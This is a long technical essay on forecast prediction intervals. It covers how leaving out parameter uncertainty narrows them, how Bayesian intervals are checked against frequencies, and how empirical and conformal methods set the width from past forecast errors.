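The formula treats a as known. Allowing for its uncertainty is hard because each forecast is computed from the one before it. An observation from j periods before the latest one has weight a(1 − a)ʲ, so the sum of squared errors on the past data contains high powers of a, and the algebra that worked for regression, where the sum was quadratic, no longer applies. ARIMA models with past shocks have the same problem, because the forecaster has to reconstruct the shocks from the coefficients she is estimating. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, concluded that this non-linearity makes an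 exact analytic solution unattainable.

The approximation often makes the interval only slightly too narrow. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, instead of exactly 0.3. The average noise variance at ten steps is then 1.90σ² instead of 1.81σ², which widens the interval by only 2 or 3%. The two values would also give slightly different central forecasts, which would widen it a little more.

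The effect of parameter uncertainty on interval width has a simple formula in only a few cases. One is a random walk with drift, where the series changes each period by a constant plus noise. Estimating the constant from n observations multiplies the width of the interval k steps ahead by √(1 + k/(n − 1)). Hyndman notes on his blog, Hyndsight, that two functions in the same forecasting package for the statistical language R treat this model differently: one includes the factor and the other omits it. With 50 observations, the factor adds 1% to the width at one step and 35% at forty steps, the longest horizon in Hyndman's illustration.

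Software then made the approximation routine. According to R's documentation for *predict.Arima*, the standard errors from R's basic ARIMA forecasts exclude the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. The page cites a 1993 textbook by Andrew Harvey as saying that the effect is small. Anyone who accepts the default output is therefore using plug-in estimates, perhaps without realizing there was a choice.

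Computing time was another obstacle. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, recall that forecasters who derived a whole predictive distribution by algebra had to make assumptions, including that parameter estimation added no uncertainty. Simulation was already removing the need for these assumptions. Snyder and his co-authors could simulate a Bayesian interval in less than a minute per series on a Pentium computer, but at a minute per series, a company with 10,000 products would have waited a week for its forecasts.

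That excuse has largely gone. Helske and Nyblom recommend simulating from the posterior by default for autoregressions because it is so light computationally and hardly ever does worse than the plug-in. Even forecasters who don't want a prior can correct the interval. Hansen (2006), in *Interval Forecasts and Parameter Uncertainty*, stretches its endpoints by a factor that depends on how precisely they are estimated. Rudolf Beran's calibration bootstrap, which Tian and colleagues describe, adjusts the nominal level instead:

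1. Simulate a new data set from the fitted model and re-estimate the parameters from it.
2. Simulate a future outcome from the original fit, and record which percentile of the re-estimated forecast distribution it falls at.
3. Repeat many times, and find the percentiles that cut off the required share of simulated outcomes.
4. Use those percentiles, instead of 2.5 and 97.5, in the plug-in forecast from the real data.

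This reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n². In the regression with five coefficients, 100 observations and known σ, the forecaster would set the nominal level at about 95.5% to get 95% coverage.

Chatfield preferred the plain formula because it is simple. He thought the alternatives might be somewhat better calibrated but were not necessarily worth the effort, and he advised forecasters to issue 80% or 90% intervals and state their assumptions openly. Leaving out parameter uncertainty may be a smaller error than using the wrong model, but the two don't offset each other. A wrong model often makes the interval too narrow, and leaving out parameter uncertainty makes it narrower still. Helske and Nyblom cite a similar warning from the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, who thought parameter uncertainty was unlikely to cause serious forecast failure by itself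 but might matter more in combination with a misspecified model.

### How many observations are enough

The correction now takes little computation, so the case for omitting it depends on its size. In regression, the loss of coverage is roughly 0.115h. By this approximation, a forecaster needs about 23 observations per coefficient to keep the loss below half a percentage point at an average data point, and about 12 to keep it below one point. The Old Faithful regression has more than 50. Zellner's equations, with 60 lag coefficients and at most 80 quarters of data, have fewer than two.

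The threshold also applies only to single outcomes, and Chatfield limited his chapter to those. Suppose a shop has five years of monthly sales with no trend or seasonal pattern, and forecasts each month by the average of the past 60. The plug-in interval for one month loses 0.2 percentage points of coverage. The interval for the total of the next twelve months loses 2.4 points, because all twelve forecasts share the error in the average.

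Defenders of the plug-in therefore have to show that most forecasts people make are under favourable conditions, with one outcome predicted at a time, a short way ahead, from a model with few coefficients and a long record. Chatfield's limit of about 50 observations is a rule of thumb, and many business and economic series are shorter. Snyder and his co-authors tested intervals for a widely used seasonal version of exponential smoothing on quarterly series of 16, 36 and 72 observations, and only the longest of these exceeds Chatfield's limit.

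## The case for checking Bayesian intervals against frequencies

Plug-in intervals lose the most coverage on short records, so forecasters have the strongest reason to average over the coefficients there. The prior also has the most influence on short records. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, points out that a coherent Bayesian is always free to insert extremely strong prior information, so coherence alone does not guarantee a good answer. Many Bayesians therefore also ask how often an interval built by averaging would contain the outcome in repeated use.

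### Bayes to build the interval, frequencies to check it

Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, presents this position as a compromise between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. He judges Bayesian methods strong at drawing conclusions under an assumed model but weak at developing and assessing the model, and frequentist methods the reverse, so he would use each where it is strong. He credits the idea mainly to George Box and Donald Rubin. Box argued in 1980 that statisticians need Bayes' theorem to estimate parameters and sampling theory to criticise the model. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, wanted every applied Bayesian to have frequency calculations in their tool-kit. In a passage Little quotes, Rubin wants practitioners to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice", because comparing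 a Bayesian statement with actual frequencies can show that it is wrong.

Little also explains why he would not build the interval from frequencies alone. Suppose seven measurements have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the population mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the true standard deviation were known to be 1.5, the interval would be 1 ± 1.11. The experimenter then remembers other sources of error and reports that the true standard deviation is *more* than 1.5. The interval 1 ± 0.92 still has exact 95% coverage over repeated samples, but it is hard to defend because it is narrower than the interval for a standard deviation of exactly 1.5. Little knows of no interval that has exact coverage and also properly uses the new information. A Bayesian restricts the prior to standard deviations above 1.5, applies Bayes' rule and gets 1 ± 1.45.

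Box checked a model by asking whether the observed data would look unusual among data sets simulated from the prior and the model. This doesn't work when the prior is too vague to simulate from, so Rubin simulated new data sets from the posterior instead. In Little's example, about 6.5% of these simulated data sets have a variance as small as the observed one, which he considers low but not exceptional.

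A forecaster can also check a prediction interval's coverage directly. She fixes the coefficients and the noise variance, simulates a data set and one new outcome, computes the Bayesian interval from the data set, and records whether it contains the outcome. She repeats this several thousand times, then moves to other values of the coefficients. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* recommends this kind of evaluation for Bayesian procedures, in realistic situations more general than the procedures' assumptions.

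### Two cases in which coverage is exact

When the forecaster's prior and model are also the ones that generate the cases, no simulation is necessary. Imagine drawing the coefficients and noise variance from the prior, then past data D from the model, then a new outcome y. Let C(D) be the 95% Bayesian interval computed from D. The probability that it contains y is an average over all possible data sets:

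P(y in C(D)) = ∫ P(y in C(D) | D) p(D) dD.

The probability inside the integral is the interval's predictive probability. The forecaster chose the interval to make this probability 95% for every data set, so its average is also 95%. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) use the same argument in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* for regions meant to contain the parameters.

The proof doesn't depend on a linear model or normal noise. It also applies within any group of data sets that the forecaster can define from D. For example, if she keeps only the simulations with a steep estimated slope, or only those with a wide interval, coverage is still 95%. But if the coefficients come from a distribution other than the prior, the probability inside the integral is no longer 95%, and the proof fails.

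The flat prior needs a separate proof, because nobody can draw coefficients from it. The proof uses the ratio

T = (y − xᵀβ̂) / (s√(1 + h)).

The interval contains the outcome exactly when T lies between −t(n−p) and t(n−p), the multipliers in the interval formula. For a Bayesian, the past data are fixed, so β̂ and s are known, and y varies because the coefficients, the noise variance and the new noise are uncertain. Tokdar proves that T then has a t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom under the flat prior.

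For a frequentist, β and σ are fixed and the data vary. The forecast error y − xᵀβ̂ is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + h). The estimate s is independent of this error, and (n − p)s²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. Dividing the error by s√(1 + h) cancels σ, and T again has a t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. This distribution doesn't depend on β or σ, so coverage is 95% whatever their values. In the ten-point trend, the interval of 3.42s either side of the forecast for year 15 contains the outcome in 95% of repeated samples, whether the slope is 0 or 50.

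An interval with 95% coverage at every β also has 95% coverage on average over any distribution of β. This is central to Liu and colleagues' argument. They observe that an analyst can test whether the model fits the data but usually has no reliable way to test whether the prior matches the process that generates the parameters. They therefore prefer a guarantee that holds for every prior. Tokdar warns, however, that exact corrections are generally not available outside the normal linear model. There, the forecaster has to rely on simulation.

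### How an informative prior moves coverage around

A model with a single coefficient can illustrate the difference between average coverage and coverage at every β. Suppose the noise has a known standard deviation of 1, the least-squares estimate β̂ has a sampling variance of 1, and the forecast point is x = 1. The forecaster's prior for β is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

The prior and the data carry equal weight, so the posterior mean is β̂/2 and the posterior variance is 1/2. The predictive variance is 1.5, and the 95% interval is β̂/2 ± 2.40. With a flat prior it would be β̂ ± 2.77, so the informative prior makes the interval 13% narrower.

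When β is fixed, the forecast β̂/2 is on average β/2 too close to zero, and the error around this bias has variance 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Coverage is therefore the probability that a normal variable with mean β/2 and variance 1.25 lies between −2.40 and 2.40. The table also gives the average interval score, which is the width plus a penalty for misses.

| True β | Coverage, prior N(0,1) | Score, prior N(0,1) | Coverage, flat prior | Score, flat prior |
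|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% | 5.3 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 95.1% | 5.7 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 89.4% | 7.1 | 95% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 78.9% | 10.1 | 95% | 6.6 |
| average over the prior | 95% | 5.7 | 95% | 6.6 |

The last row agrees with the theorem. If β varies with variance 1, the bias β/2 raises the error variance by 1/4 to 1.5, which equals the predictive variance. Coverage is above 95% for values of β within about one unit of zero, where the prior puts 68% of its probability. Coverage falls steeply further out, but the prior gives only 0.3% probability to values more than 3 units from zero.

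If the prior is right, the narrower interval gives the forecaster a better score on average and the same coverage, but if β is 3, she misses four times as often as she expects. Ten times as much information, which lowers the sampling variance to 0.1, raises coverage at β = 3 to 94.3%.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In practice, a forecaster sees one sequence of outcomes rather than repeated draws from her prior. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) asks what track record she should expect. Dawid's example is a meteorologist who gives an interval for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, learns the outcome, and updates her beliefs before making the next forecast.

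When the forecaster issues a 95% interval, its probability of containing the outcome is 95% given everything he knows, whatever the record of earlier hits and misses. According to his own beliefs, the hits are therefore independent, and by the law of large numbers their share tends to 95%. The forecaster here corrects the error in his coefficients a little after every outcome, whereas forecasts made together from one fit all share the same error.

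Dawid's theorem is more general. An examiner may test any days she likes, provided she decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known. She might count only the forecasts that follow a miss, or only those made in winter. If she selects infinitely many days, the forecaster is certain that the share of hits among them will approach 95%.

This result depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, conclude that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but may not expect this without feedback. For example, someone who forecasts the next twenty years from a single trend line should expect her hits and misses to cluster.

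Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals miss 15 or more times in 100 forecasts, which by his own beliefs had a chance of about one in 7,000. Most people would widen the next interval. But the forecaster has already updated his beliefs on all 100 outcomes, and they still give the next interval a probability of 95%, so he contradicts himself if he widens it and still calls it a 95% interval. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates sequential forecasts is incoherent, and that a coherent forecaster must give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, even though real forecasters are rarely well calibrated.

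Dawid's remedy is for forecasters to treat their own probability distribution like a forecasting system bought from someone else, using it tentatively and modifying or replacing it when the record contradicts it. He accepts that this is incoherent and admits that the replacement may perform no better.

Joseph Kadane, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, defended coherence in a comment on Dawid's paper. He accepted the theorem but noted that the forecaster's distribution would have to include a response to every possible future observation and discovery, which no human can work out in advance. He saw no reason for a forecaster who had done so to change her mind after a run of misses, because she had already stated how she would respond to it. This defence is less useful to someone whose ordinary regression model only roughly approximates her opinions, because a run of misses can show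 her that the approximation is poor.

Dawid had left open whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proves that none can be. He supposes that the true probability of rain depends on the probability a forecaster announces. If the announced probability is 50% or less, the true probability is 50 percentage points higher. If it is more than 50%, the true probability is 100% minus the announced one. It then rains on 80% of the days when the forecaster announces 30%, and on 30% of the days when the forecaster announces 70%. No announced probability matches the frequency of rain, whatever the forecaster's prior.

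Real weather does not respond to forecasts in this way, so Oakes's example can't be used to judge how often calibration fails. It does show that any guarantee of calibration needs an assumption about how the data arise. One sufficient assumption, given by Dawid, is that the model contains the true process and the prior does not exclude it. Under mild conditions, the posterior then settles on the true process and the forecasts become calibrated. In the one-coefficient example with β = 3, the forecaster would miss too often at first, but her coverage would approach 95% as the data accumulated. She would not have this guarantee under any prior if the likelihood were wrong.

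### Priors chosen for their coverage

A forecaster who wants coverage at fixed parameter values can choose a prior that provides it. The flat prior gives exact coverage in the normal linear model, but other priors that statisticians call non-informative do not. Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule for deriving a prior from the model. When applied to all p coefficients and σ together, the rule gives a prior density proportional to 1/σᵖ⁺¹, whereas the flat prior is proportional to 1/σ. The extra powers of σ in the denominator give more weight to small values of σ.

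In the ten-point trend, this reduces the multiplier of s√(1 + h) from 2.31 to 1.99. Coverage is then 91.9% for every slope, noise variance and forecast year, even though the model is correct and the prior is supposed to be uninformative. With the 107 eruptions of Old Faithful, coverage would be 94.8%.

Datta, Ghosh and colleagues (2000), in *Bayesian prediction with approximate frequentist validity*, work out which priors make the Bayesian probability of a prediction region approximately match its coverage over repeated samples when the samples are large. They do this for the quantiles of the predictive distribution and for the region where its density is highest. Datta and Mukerjee (2003), in *Probability Matching Priors for Predicting a Dependent Variable*, extend the method to an outcome that depends on a predictor and apply it to regression models.

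A statistician who matches the coverage of predictions does not have to decide which parameter matters. Matching the coverage of parameters requires that decision, because a prior that gives the right coverage for one coefficient may give the wrong coverage for another, or for their ratio. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) favours studying predictive distributions because the choice of parameters then becomes irrelevant. Datta and colleagues confirm that their priors do not depend on whether the model is written in terms of σ, σ² or log σ. They add that it may be possible to keep any given prior and adjust the interval instead, so that its Bayesian probability and its coverage agree in large samples.

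These results are for large samples, however, where most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same interval. A forecaster with ten observations still has to check whether the approximation is good enough.

### Few studies and many coefficients

Samples of ten are normal in meta-analysis, which combines the estimates from several clinical trials. In a random-effects model, each trial has its own true effect, and these effects vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. Each published estimate adds a sampling error whose variance the analyst treats as known. The model resembles a regression with only an intercept, except that it has two sources of noise. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true effect in a future trial 95% of the time.

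In *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019), Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues tested this interval under 11 non-informative priors for τ, all combined with the same very wide prior for μ. They simulated meta-analyses of 4 to 20 trials, 10,000 for each setting, and counted how often the interval contained the new trial's true effect. With fewer than ten trials, no prior gave accurate coverage in every setting.

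With seven trials, six of the 11 priors gave coverage at or above 95%, often with very wide intervals. Three gave less than 95% once the trials differed appreciably. The other two gave more than 95% when the trials were similar and less than 95% when they differed more. Coverage fell below 90% in some settings under the prior named after William DuMouchel. Two priors that are both meant to be vague performed quite differently, although they differed only in whether their constants were 0.001 or 0.01. Four of the priors were accurate when there were 12 or more trials with moderate variation between them.

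The flat prior gives exact coverage in ordinary regression because dividing the prediction error by s cancels σ. In meta-analysis, the spread of the estimates reflects both τ and sampling errors of different sizes, so no similar division cancels τ. Data from a few trials are often consistent with both a τ near zero and a large one, and the prior then determines the width of the interval.

The choice of prior can change a medical conclusion. In a meta-analysis of 22 trials of antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain, the prediction interval included zero under six priors and excluded it under five. The most widely used non-Bayesian interval is not a safe alternative, because its coverage was too low in nearly all the simulations. Hamaguchi and colleagues prefer a bootstrap-based method, which three of them had helped develop and which had kept its nominal coverage in their earlier simulations.

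Large data sets do not always remove the influence of the prior either. If the number of coefficients grows along with the number of observations, the information about each coefficient can stay limited. Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*, study this case. The forecaster assumes one distribution for the coefficients, while another generates them. Lee and colleagues derive the coverage of a credible interval for the mean outcome at a given x, averaged over the true coefficients. In the limit it equals

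P(|Z| ≤ 1.96 √(V/E)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, V is the posterior variance and E is the actual mean squared error of the centre of the interval. If the prior is right, V equals E and coverage is 95%. If it is wrong, they generally differ, and the gap remains however large the data set becomes.

The one-coefficient example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are many coefficients, each with a sampling variance of 1 and a normal prior with variance 1, but the coefficients are actually drawn with variance 4. Then V is 0.5 and E is 1.25 for each coefficient, so the credible interval for a sum of them covers the true sum 78% of the time. If they are drawn with variance 0.25 instead, coverage is 98.7%.

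A wrong prior distorts the coverage of prediction intervals less, because the noise of a single outcome adds equally to the variance the model assumes and to the actual variance of the error. With noise of variance 1 and x = 1 for one coefficient, coverage is 89% instead of 78% when the coefficient is actually drawn with variance 4. In the random designs that Lee and colleagues analyse, the number of coefficients grows more slowly than the number of observations, so the average leverage p/n tends to zero. For a new case that resembles the old ones, nearly all of the interval's width then comes from noise, and a wrong prior does little harm. It matters more for averages of many outcomes and for unusual cases.

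Liu and colleagues ran simulations closer to everyday regression, with 100 observations and both the mean and the noise depending on the predictors. Bayesian regions for the parameters had adequate coverage when the prior matched the distribution that generated the coefficients. When the coefficients were fixed, the regions could cover them too rarely, especially when one region had to contain all the parameters, and coverage was worse with ten terms in each equation than with three. A vaguer prior did not reliably help. In a different model, for correlations between test scores, the usual Bayesian regions had good coverage and were sometimes too wide. Because coverage can differ from the nominal level, Liu and colleagues propose adjusting each region by simulation until its coverage reaches that level even at the least favourable parameter values on its boundary.

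### The subjectivist's reply

A subjective Bayesian can accept that coverage is 78.9% at β = 3 and still see no reason to widen the interval. If the prior expresses her beliefs, she considers a β that far from zero very improbable, and she would have to make every interval 15% wider to guard against it. She wants the right probability given the data she observes, since she will never know the value of β.

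By that standard, the flat-prior interval is the faulty one. If the estimate β̂ is 3, the interval runs from 0.23 to 5.77 and has a probability of only 85% under her beliefs. If the estimate is 0, the probability is 97.6%. So even though the interval has exact coverage at every β, she cannot honestly call it a 95% interval once she has seen the data. *The calibration question* (1984) similarly argues that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event.

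The reply works for someone who believes the prior. Liu and colleagues report that psychologists who use Bayesian methods seldom justify their priors as beliefs and mostly rely on defaults. A forecaster who took the prior from her software has not judged β = 3 to be improbable, so she cannot dismiss poor coverage at that value. A public agency whose readers disagree about β cannot dismiss it either.

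Even a convinced subjectivist may want to know when the data contradict her prior. In the one-coefficient example, the prior implies that β̂ has variance 2, so an estimate further than 2.77 from zero should occur 5% of the time. A check of the kind Box proposed would flag such an estimate. If β is 3, however, the check flags only 59% of data sets, and in the rest the forecaster would keep using an interval centred too close to zero.

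She can also guard against low coverage in advance by using a wider prior. If she doubles its standard deviation to 2, coverage rises to 93.8% at β = 3 and stays above 90% until β is nearly 5, but her interval is then only 5% narrower than the flat-prior one, instead of 13%. The statistician Peter Hoff instead uses intervals that keep their coverage at every β, with the prior serving only to shorten them where she expects β to lie.

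## The case for setting the width from past errors

The flat-prior interval has exact coverage whatever the coefficients are, but only if the outcomes follow a linear model with normal noise of constant size. To avoid relying on that assumption, some forecasters take the central forecast from any model they like, measure how far its earlier forecasts missed, and make the interval wide enough to have covered 95% of the earlier outcomes.

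### Intervals from a record of misses

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, trace this approach to a 1971 paper by Williams and Goodman. In their version, someone with 120 observations who wants a forecast ten steps ahead proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to the first 30 observations, forecast the 40th, and record the error.
2. Move the window of 30 along by one observation, refit, and record the next error. Continue to the end of the record, which gives 81 errors.
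3. Forecast ten steps past the end of the record from the last 30 observations. For a 95% interval, add to this forecast the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the 81 errors.

The errors must come from outcomes outside the fitting window. Least squares pulls the line towards the cases used for fitting, so a residual at a point with leverage h has variance σ²(1 − h), while the error in forecasting a new outcome at that point has variance σ²(1 + h). At h = 0.25, the forecast error's standard deviation is 29% larger than the residual's. A forecast error also includes the noise, the error in the coefficients and any error from using the wrong model, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate these separately. If the model's forecasts are usually too low, most of the recorded errors are positive and the interval moves up.

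Lee and Scholtes keep the window at a fixed length because a growing window would mix errors from early, poorly estimated fits with errors from later, better ones. They prove that, with a fixed window, coverage approaches the nominal level as the record grows, even if the model is wrong. The proof assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

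They also simulated 1,000 series of 120 observations for each of several combinations of true process and forecasting model. The table gives the coverage of nominal 80% intervals for some of these combinations. AR(1) is a first-order autoregression that keeps returning to its mean, unlike a random walk.

| True process | Forecasting model | Steps ahead | Width from the model | Width from past errors |
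|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | AR(1) | 1 | 79% | 78% |
| AR(1) | AR(1) | 10 | 74% | 73% |
| AR(1) | AR(1), forecasts shifted by one noise standard deviation | 1 | 59% | 78% |
| AR(1) | random walk | 10 | 92% | 76% |
| random walk | AR(1) | 10 | 67% | 71% |

Setting the width from past errors brings no improvement when the model is right, but it helps a great deal when the forecasts are biased. It helps less in the last row, where the series is not stationary and the proof doesn't apply.

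Economists disagree about which of these two models suits exchange rates, so Lee and Scholtes tried both on monthly rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies. One month ahead, the two kinds of interval performed similarly. With the autoregression, for example, nominal 95% intervals for the Canadian dollar covered 89% of outcomes when the width came from the model and 91% when it came from past errors. Over horizons of up to ten months, the coverage of the model-based intervals depended heavily on the choice of model, while the coverage of the intervals from past errors depended on it much less.

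The method needs a long record. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead. Even with 120, the third-smallest and third-largest of the 81 errors set the ends of a 95% interval at ten steps.

### A guarantee from ranks

Conformal prediction, which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced in 1998, also sets the width from past errors, but its guarantee holds for samples of any size. The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, whatever the population's distribution.

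The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, give the steps:

1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a held-out set of m cases.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Forecast each held-out case and sort the m absolute errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 95% interval, multiply m + 1 by 0.95 and round up to a whole number k.
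5. Forecast the new case and go the k-th smallest absolute error, q, to either side.

The proof compares the new case's absolute error with the m held-out ones. The model was not fitted to any of these m + 1 cases, and their order carries no information, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1 (ties can be broken at random). The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than q. That means at most k − 1 of the held-out errors are smaller than the new one, so its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is k/(m + 1), which is at least 95% because of the rounding in step 4.

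With 99 held-out errors, k is 95, so the half-width is the 95th smallest error and coverage is exactly 95%. With 19 errors, k is 19, so the half-width is the largest error. With 18 errors, k is still 19, but there is no 19th error, so the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide. The extra 1 in m + 1 matters in small samples. With 20 errors, using the 19th smallest gives coverage of only 19/21, or 90.5%, even though 19 is 95% of 20.

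The proof doesn't involve coefficients, noise or a prior, but the 95% is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new cases. For independent cases, the coverage from a single set of 99 errors varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) aims for a stricter guarantee that, with a stated confidence, coverage from the data in hand is at least the nominal level.

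### What a Bayesian model can contribute

The rank argument works for any score that measures how badly a case fits the forecast, as long as the forecaster calculates it the same way for every case. A Bayesian linear model can supply the score. Deliu and Liseo discuss several choices, including the distance between the outcome and the mean of the predictive distribution, and the predictive density at the outcome. Another is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the ordinary Bayesian interval, counted as negative if it falls inside. Ranking these distances moves both ends of every Bayesian interval outward, or inward, by the same amount, so intervals that the model made wider stay wider.

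When the width is set from held-out errors, a bad prior widens the interval but doesn't reduce its coverage. In the one-coefficient example of the previous section, suppose that the true β and its estimate are both 3. The prior, centred on zero, pulls the forecast at x = 1 down to 1.5, and the Bayesian interval 1.5 ± 2.40 covers only 82% of new outcomes at that x. Held-out outcomes at x = 1 exceed the forecast by 1.5 on average, so a large number of them would give a half-width of about 3.14 and restore coverage to 95%. A forecaster who ignored the prior and forecast 3 would have needed a half-width of only 1.96. The coverage guarantee holds only if the forecaster chooses the prior without looking at the held-out outcomes.

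Deliu and Liseo tested several of these scores on a problem without predictors. Each simulated data set had 20 observations, all counts of successes in 20 trials with success probability 0.7, and the nominal level was 90%. Across 1,000 repetitions with a standard non-informative prior, the conformal intervals covered at least 90% of new counts but had no clear advantage over the ordinary Bayesian interval. With strong priors that conflicted with the data, the Bayesian interval's coverage fell below 90%, while the conformal interval became wide enough to keep its coverage above 90%.

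### Using every case twice

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting the model. A forecaster who held out 59 of the 107 Old Faithful eruptions would have 48 left for fitting the line, and the half-width would be the third-largest of the 59 errors. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by testing every possible value of the new outcome. The forecaster adds a candidate value to the data as if it had occurred, refits the model to all n + 1 cases, and scores each case. She keeps the candidate unless its score is among the worst 5%. When the candidate is the true outcome, all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so its score is among the worst 5% at most 5% of the time.

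Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, apply this to ridge regression, whose forecasts are the posterior means under a normal prior centred on zero with the same variance for every coefficient. Earlier writers called such a step "de-Bayesing" or "frequentizing". Burnaev and Vovk rank signed residuals and exclude candidate values for the new case whose residuals rank at either extreme. In large samples, the upper end of the interval is the usual forecast plus one of the largest past residuals, after each residual is rescaled slightly based on its predictors and those of the new case.

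Their main result concerns what a forecaster loses by using conformal intervals when the normal linear model is correct. With a fixed number of predictors and a known noise variance, the difference between the conformal and Bayesian endpoints is approximately normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation that shrinks like 1/√n. For a 95% interval from a model with an intercept, that standard deviation is about 2.5σ/√n. For Old Faithful, this is about 1.6 minutes at each end of an interval with a half-width of 13.4 minutes. This variation would worsen the average interval score by about 3%. At the 99% level, the standard deviation is almost twice as large, because the conformal endpoints depend on a few extreme residuals, whereas the Bayesian endpoints use the tails of the normal curve.

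A 3% loss is a small loss to accept for protection against a wrong model, but Burnaev and Vovk's result is for large samples and doesn't cover models in which the number of predictors grows with the data.

### Conformal Bayes

For most Bayesian models, refitting for each candidate value would take too long. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, reweight existing posterior draws instead. Adding one case to the data multiplies the posterior by the probability density of that case, so a forecaster who already has several thousand draws can weight each by the density it gives to the candidate. The weighted draws approximate the posterior that a refit would produce, and she can use them to calculate the predictive density at every case.

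One test of the method used a linear regression that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. Each of 50 random splits used 70% of the patients to fit the model and 30% to check nominal 80% intervals. The test compared two priors for the noise, a reasonable one and one that strongly favoured noise that was far too small.

| Prior for the noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
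|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| far too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

With the reasonable prior, the conformal interval was less than 2% wider than the Bayesian one, and with the bad prior its width did not change. This was a favourable test for the conformal method, because the bad prior made the model overconfident but did not harm its central forecasts. A prior that pulled the coefficients towards wrong values would have widened the conformal interval. Drawing from the posterior took more than 20 seconds, and the conformal step took less than one. That step reweights the existing draws instead of refitting the model with the new case. The weights can become unreliable if the new case has very high leverage, because the draws then approximate the refitted posterior poorly.

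Fong and Holmes recommend reporting both conformal and Bayesian intervals, and treating a large difference between them as a sign that something is wrong with the model. They find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully, because it gives a probability based on the data actually observed. Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, instead tunes the predictive distribution. He gives the past cases random weights and adjusts how uneven the weights are to improve either coverage or the probability assigned to the outcomes.

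### The narrowest interval with fixed coverage

If every valid score gives at least 95% coverage, the forecaster can choose the one she expects to give the narrowest intervals. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, proves that under mild conditions, using the Bayesian predictive density as the score minimises the expected width, averaged over the prior, among all methods with the same coverage under every distribution of the data.

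Hoff also constructs such intervals for linear regression with normal noise. He again tests every candidate outcome y. From the past data and the candidate, he computes z, the sum over all n + 1 cases of each case's predictors times its outcome. Given z, the distribution of y does not depend on β, so for each z he can choose a set of outcomes with exactly 95% probability, which gives 95% coverage at every β. He uses the prior to choose the sets that make the final intervals shortest on average.

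The one-coefficient example, where the noise, the estimate and the prior all have variance 1, shows how the prior changes the interval:

| Estimate β̂ | Flat prior | Bayesian, prior N(0,1) | Hoff, prior N(0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.77 to 2.77 | −2.40 to 2.40 | −2.36 to 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 5.77 | −0.90 to 3.90 | −0.82 to 5.33 |

Hoff's interval is 15% narrower than the flat-prior interval when the estimate agrees with the prior, but 11% wider when the estimate is 3, because it then has to cover values near the prior mean as well as values near the estimate. The Bayesian interval stays narrow in both cases, so it misses too often when β is far from zero.

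In a simulated regression with 100 observations and 75 correlated predictors, Hoff's nominal 90% intervals were only about 10% narrower than the standard ones under the tightest prior he tried, and the advantage shrank as the prior became wider. When the true coefficients had four times the variance that the prior assumed, his intervals were still narrower if the coefficients were small but could be wider if they were large. Coverage remained 90% throughout. In regression, his method protects only against a wrong prior. It still assumes a linear model and normal noise, while the conformal version requires neither.

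### Right on average, again

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases, so its intervals can still cover too few cases in an identifiable group. In the first section's example, waits vary more after long eruptions than after short ones. Ranking the absolute errors from long and short eruptions together would again give a single width that covers too few of the waits after long eruptions.

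Forecasters can reduce the problem by dividing each error by the standard deviation that a model predicts for that case, but how much this helps depends on how well the model predicts those standard deviations. They can also rank the errors separately within each group, which guarantees coverage in every group but requires at least 19 held-out cases in each for a 95% interval. Deliu and Liseo cite a proof that, without further assumptions, intervals with guaranteed coverage at every value of a continuous predictor would have to be infinitely wide.

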